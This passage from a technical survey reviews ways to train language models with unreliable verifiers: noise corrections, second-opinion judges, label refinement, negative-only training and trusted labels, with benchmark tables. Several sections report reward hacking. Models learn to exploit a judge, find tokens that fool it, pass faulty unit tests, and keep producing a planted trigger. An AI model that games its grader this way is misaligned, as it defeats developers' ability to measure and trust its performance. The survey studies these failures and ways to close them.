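Cai and colleagues proposed a forward correction, which avoids dividing by J. It weights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average. One weighting that does this is FNR for an accepted response and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. With an FNR and an FPR of 0.1, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9, and the averages are:

- Correct response: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0
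- Wrong response: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.8

Training leaves correct responses alone on average and makes wrong ones less likely, with a strength of J. The weights never exceed 1 in size, so a small J doesn't inflate them, but the signal stays as weak as before.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai's team estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. When the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the team's corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

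### Five algorithms and wrong reference answers

Both corrections assume that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether a response is correct. Wrong reference answers break this assumption, and a correction that treats all accepted responses alike can't separate correct responses from those that match a wrong reference answer.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction and four other algorithms on their mathematics problems, with wrong answers from the model itself as half of the references. They gave the forward correction the true noise rates, which a developer would not know. The other algorithms were:

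- Dr. GRPO.
- TIS, which corrects for differences between the model as it generates responses and the model as it is trained.
- DAPO, which drops groups whose rewards are all equal and lets probabilities rise by more than they can fall in one update.
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping limits to the advantages.

All five algorithms ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO on clean data. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, but this is weak evidence against them, because an algorithm could gain a lot on four tests and still miss that mark. No algorithm beat plain GRPO on pass@k either, which is more convincing.

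Four of the five algorithms were not designed for wrong labels, so their failure is unsurprising. DAPO could help with inactive references, because it drops groups in which no response matches the reference. But the wrong answers in this dataset were ones the model tends to give, so they produce groups in which some responses match and others don't, and DAPO keeps those groups.

The forward correction also failed on the human errors in BIRD, the collection of database questions. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data, while models trained with plain GRPO scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

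### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a language model only needs to check the rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues built TinyV to do this by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 labelled examples. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It added only 6% to the training compute.

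The team trained two models on 5,000 mathematics problems where the rules were known to have rejected correct answers. The team's own test, HardVerify-Math, has 250 questions whose answers are hard to check.

| Model | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| | Rules and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
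| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| | Rules and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but they fall to 0.2 and 1.6 points without HardVerify-Math. Since the team also chose training problems with many false negatives, the benefit on an ordinary mathematics dataset would probably be smaller.

The second opinion helped most early in training. At that stage, the rules marked every response wrong on about half of the questions, while larger language models did so on only 35%. The rules alone would have produced no update from the roughly 15% of questions where only the larger models judged a response correct.

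Huang and colleagues' combination of rules and a judge works in the same way. Gupta and Joshi report that it improves results by 2.3 points and increases training time by 25.7%. When Huang's team used a fine-tuned judge instead, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge.

### Why a much better verifier trains a slightly better model

Gupta and Joshi also cite xVerify, a trained verifier that was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify in fixed tests but gained only 0.8 points when used as a reward. The formula for the gap in advantage, J/σ, helps explain this. If the rules accept 90% of correct responses and no wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, the gap is 1.81, compared with 2.0 for a perfect verifier. So even perfect verification would speed up learning by only about 10%.

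Groups also protect against false negatives. If four of eight responses are correct and the verifier accepts only half of correct responses, there is a 94% chance that it accepts at least one of the four, so the model still learns something from nearly all such questions. Hard questions are less protected, because the chance is only 50% if just one response is correct.

A second opinion can also add false positives. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the correct answers that the rules above reject, which raises the TPR from 0.90 to 0.98. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, J rises from 0.90 to 0.93. If it accepts 10% of them, J falls to 0.88, so the signal is worse than before the repair. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported, so it is unclear how close TinyV comes to making the signal worse.

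The calculation is more favourable for web questions, where rules reject far more correct answers. On WebInstruct-verified, the same judge would raise Math-Verify's J from about 0.47 to 0.79, even if it accepted 10% of wrong answers. But *General-Reasoner*'s trained verifier improved MMLU-Pro scores by only 2 points over rules.

### Closing loopholes in judges and tests

For judges, the more urgent task is to remove false positives that a model can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for tokens that fool a judge, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other tokens that the improved judge accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might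 find them too.

Faulty unit tests can be cheap to repair. In one surveyed study, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives on a set of programming tasks. In another, an automatic process repaired 9 of 11 tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60.

### Replacing doubtful reference answers

Yang and colleagues correct reference answers during training, using the model's own responses. They had found that accuracy on questions with wrong references rises at first, because the model learns from the other questions. Their method, Online Label Refinement, looks for correct answers that emerge in this way:

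1. Train on the given references for the first few passes over the data (five worked best). At each pass, record the most common answer to every question and the share of responses that give it.
2. From then on, fit a straight line to each question's recorded shares. The line's slope has to exceed a threshold, for which 0.05 worked best.
3. Check that the current most common answer is also the one that has most often been the most common so far.
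4. If both conditions hold, use this answer as the reference. Otherwise, use the original one.

Suppose the stored answer to the stone question is wrongly "10 m/s", but the model's most common answer is "20 m/s" in each of five passes, with shares of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 8. The share rises with a slope of 0.10 per pass, so "20 m/s" becomes the reference. If the model's most common answer is instead "10 m/s", the method keeps the error, because a growing majority for a wrong answer also meets both conditions.

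The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests after training with inactive references, which its responses practically never match, and with active ones. The model averaged 24.8 before training.

| Share of wrong references | Inactive, without → with refinement | Active, without → with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 → 44.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 → 44.4 | 37.0 → 38.7 |
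| 50% | 36.1 → 44.9 | 35.5 → 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 → 38.9 | 35.0 → 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 → 37.4 | 21.7 → 25.1 |

Refinement helped in all ten cases. With up to 50% inactive references, the model scored about as well as with 10%. The individual gains are uncertain, though. With active references, the refined model did better at 50% noise than at 30%, which suggests that scores can vary by 3 points or more between runs. At 90%, refinement only brought the model back to its starting level.

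In the run with 50% active references, the method selected more than 40% of the questions, and its new references were correct over 90% of the time. Dropping either condition lowered this accuracy by about 20 points. Using majority answers for every question, without any reference answers, gave an average of 36.9, compared with 41.9 for refinement, so the original references were still useful even though half were wrong.

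The method adds negligible computing time, but it needs several passes over the data before it can start. Yang's team used 800 problems, and 4,000 in a larger test, where the gains were 3.6 and 5.6 points. A developer with hundreds of thousands of web questions may train on each only once or twice, which is too few times to measure a trend.

### Trusting only rejections

Some verifiers, such as small sets of unit tests, are reliable when they reject an answer but not when they accept one. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that between 21% and 65% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong, across three sets of programming tasks.

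Their method, NOPO, never rewards an accepted response and only makes rejected ones less likely. The forward correction does the same if the false negative rate is zero, since its weights are then 0 and −1. But making wrong responses less likely doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead, so the model may make new mistakes. NOPO limits this risk in two ways.

First, it pushes a response down less once that response has become rarer than it was in a reference model. The loss for a rejected response is

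loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the current model and the reference model, and β controls how abruptly the push fades. Second, NOPO multiplies the loss by the share of accepted responses in the group, so the weight is 0.25 when 4 of 16 responses pass. If none pass, the weight is zero, because the group contains no better response to move towards.

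The team compared NOPO with GRPO on programming, logic and mathematics. Averaged over five tests, Qwen3-4B's pass@16 rose from 46.9 to 52.9 with NOPO and to 48.9 with GRPO. The order changes when the model has only one attempt, as results on two of the programming tests show.

| Test | Method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before training | 25.0 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
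| | GRPO | 37.2 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| | NOPO | 26.9 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Before training | 26.0 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| | GRPO | 29.4 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| | NOPO | 25.3 | 33.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

With one attempt per problem, NOPO scored 10 points below GRPO on CodeContests and slightly below the untrained model on LiveCodeBench. NOPO keeps the model's responses varied, which helps only if someone can pick the correct response out of many. That requires a reliable verifier, and NOPO was designed for situations that lack one.

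NOPO is also poorly suited to web answers checked by rules, where rejections are less reliable than acceptances. It would make every wrongly rejected response less likely. It suits tests that are too lenient, as long as they don't also reject correct programs.

### Weights instead of filters

An unreliable verifier can still be useful if it influences the reference answer without deciding it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that chose reference answers by majority vote and used a verifier to give some votes more weight. Only 25% to 39% of the responses the verifier accepted were correct, but weighted voting still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the responses the verifier rejected made the results worse.

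Suppose seven responses to the stone question give "20 m/s" and four give "10 m/s", and the verifier accepts one of the "20 m/s" responses and two of the "10 m/s" responses. If only accepted responses count, "10 m/s" wins by two votes to one. If all responses count and accepted ones count double, "20 m/s" wins by eight to six. With double counting, a few wrong verdicts can change the result only when the vote is close.

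### Adding some gold

The most direct way to deal with wrong reference answers is to correct them. Zhu and Kang did this for BIRD, and all five models got better results. Across 600 questions, only two disagreements about a correction needed a third person to settle them. Gupta and Joshi call such re-checking the only remedy for wrong references, but Yang's results suggest that a model can correct some of them itself.

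Trusted labels can also stabilise training on a model's own majority answers, which otherwise tends to collapse. In one study in the survey, trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but random selection did not help. El Mansouri's team also had trusted answers to 20% of their problems, but used them only to estimate two error rates and left those problems out of training.

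Formal proof can replace some human checking in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that uses a majority answer only if a program can translate it into the formal language Lean and prove it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. The translation can go wrong, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, so this check is also a silver signal.

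Another option is to use a trusted verifier for some training steps and a cheap one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted loopholes in arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the trusted verifier was used at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required it at every second step, which saves at most half the cost of gold verification. The model also kept producing the trigger, so it might exploit the loophole again once the trusted checks stop.

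For fine-tuning, the best time to use a trusted check is before training. Gupta and Joshi report that keeping only the teacher's solutions that actually solve the problem, rather than those that pass the faulty test, removes cheating that a student would otherwise inherit.

### Matching repairs to errors

| Repair | Errors it has handled | Errors it has not been shown to handle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
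| Backward correction | Random flips; errors of some reward models | Wrong references; exploitable false positives | Trusted answers to estimate both error rates |
| Forward correction | Random flips; rejection of certain formats | Wrong references (failed in two tests); exploitable false positives | A small model to re-check some rejections |
| Second opinion on rejections | False negatives of rule-based verifiers | Wrong references; exploitable false positives, which it can add | 6% to 26% more training cost or time |
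| Fine-tuned judge that rejects known triggers | Exploitable false positives already found | New triggers | A search for triggers |
| Repaired unit tests | False positives of weak tests | Gaps that nobody has found | Work on each set of tests |
| Refinement by majority answers | Wrong references, mainly at noise levels up to 50% | Mistakes that most of the model's responses share | Several passes over the data |
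| Negative-only training | False positives of weak tests, judged by pass@16 | False negatives; wrong references | Lower accuracy with one attempt |
| Weighted votes | Majority answers with an unreliable verifier | Mistakes shared by a clear majority | Running the extra verifier |
| Re-checked references | Wrong and incomplete references | Faulty comparisons; loopholes in the verifier | Expert time for each question |
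| Trusted labels for 20% of problems | Collapse under majority voting | Collapse when the problems are chosen at random | Labels for selected problems |
| Trusted verifier at some steps | Plateaus and collapse in arithmetic | Lasting removal of the trigger | Trusted checks at 10% to 50% of steps |
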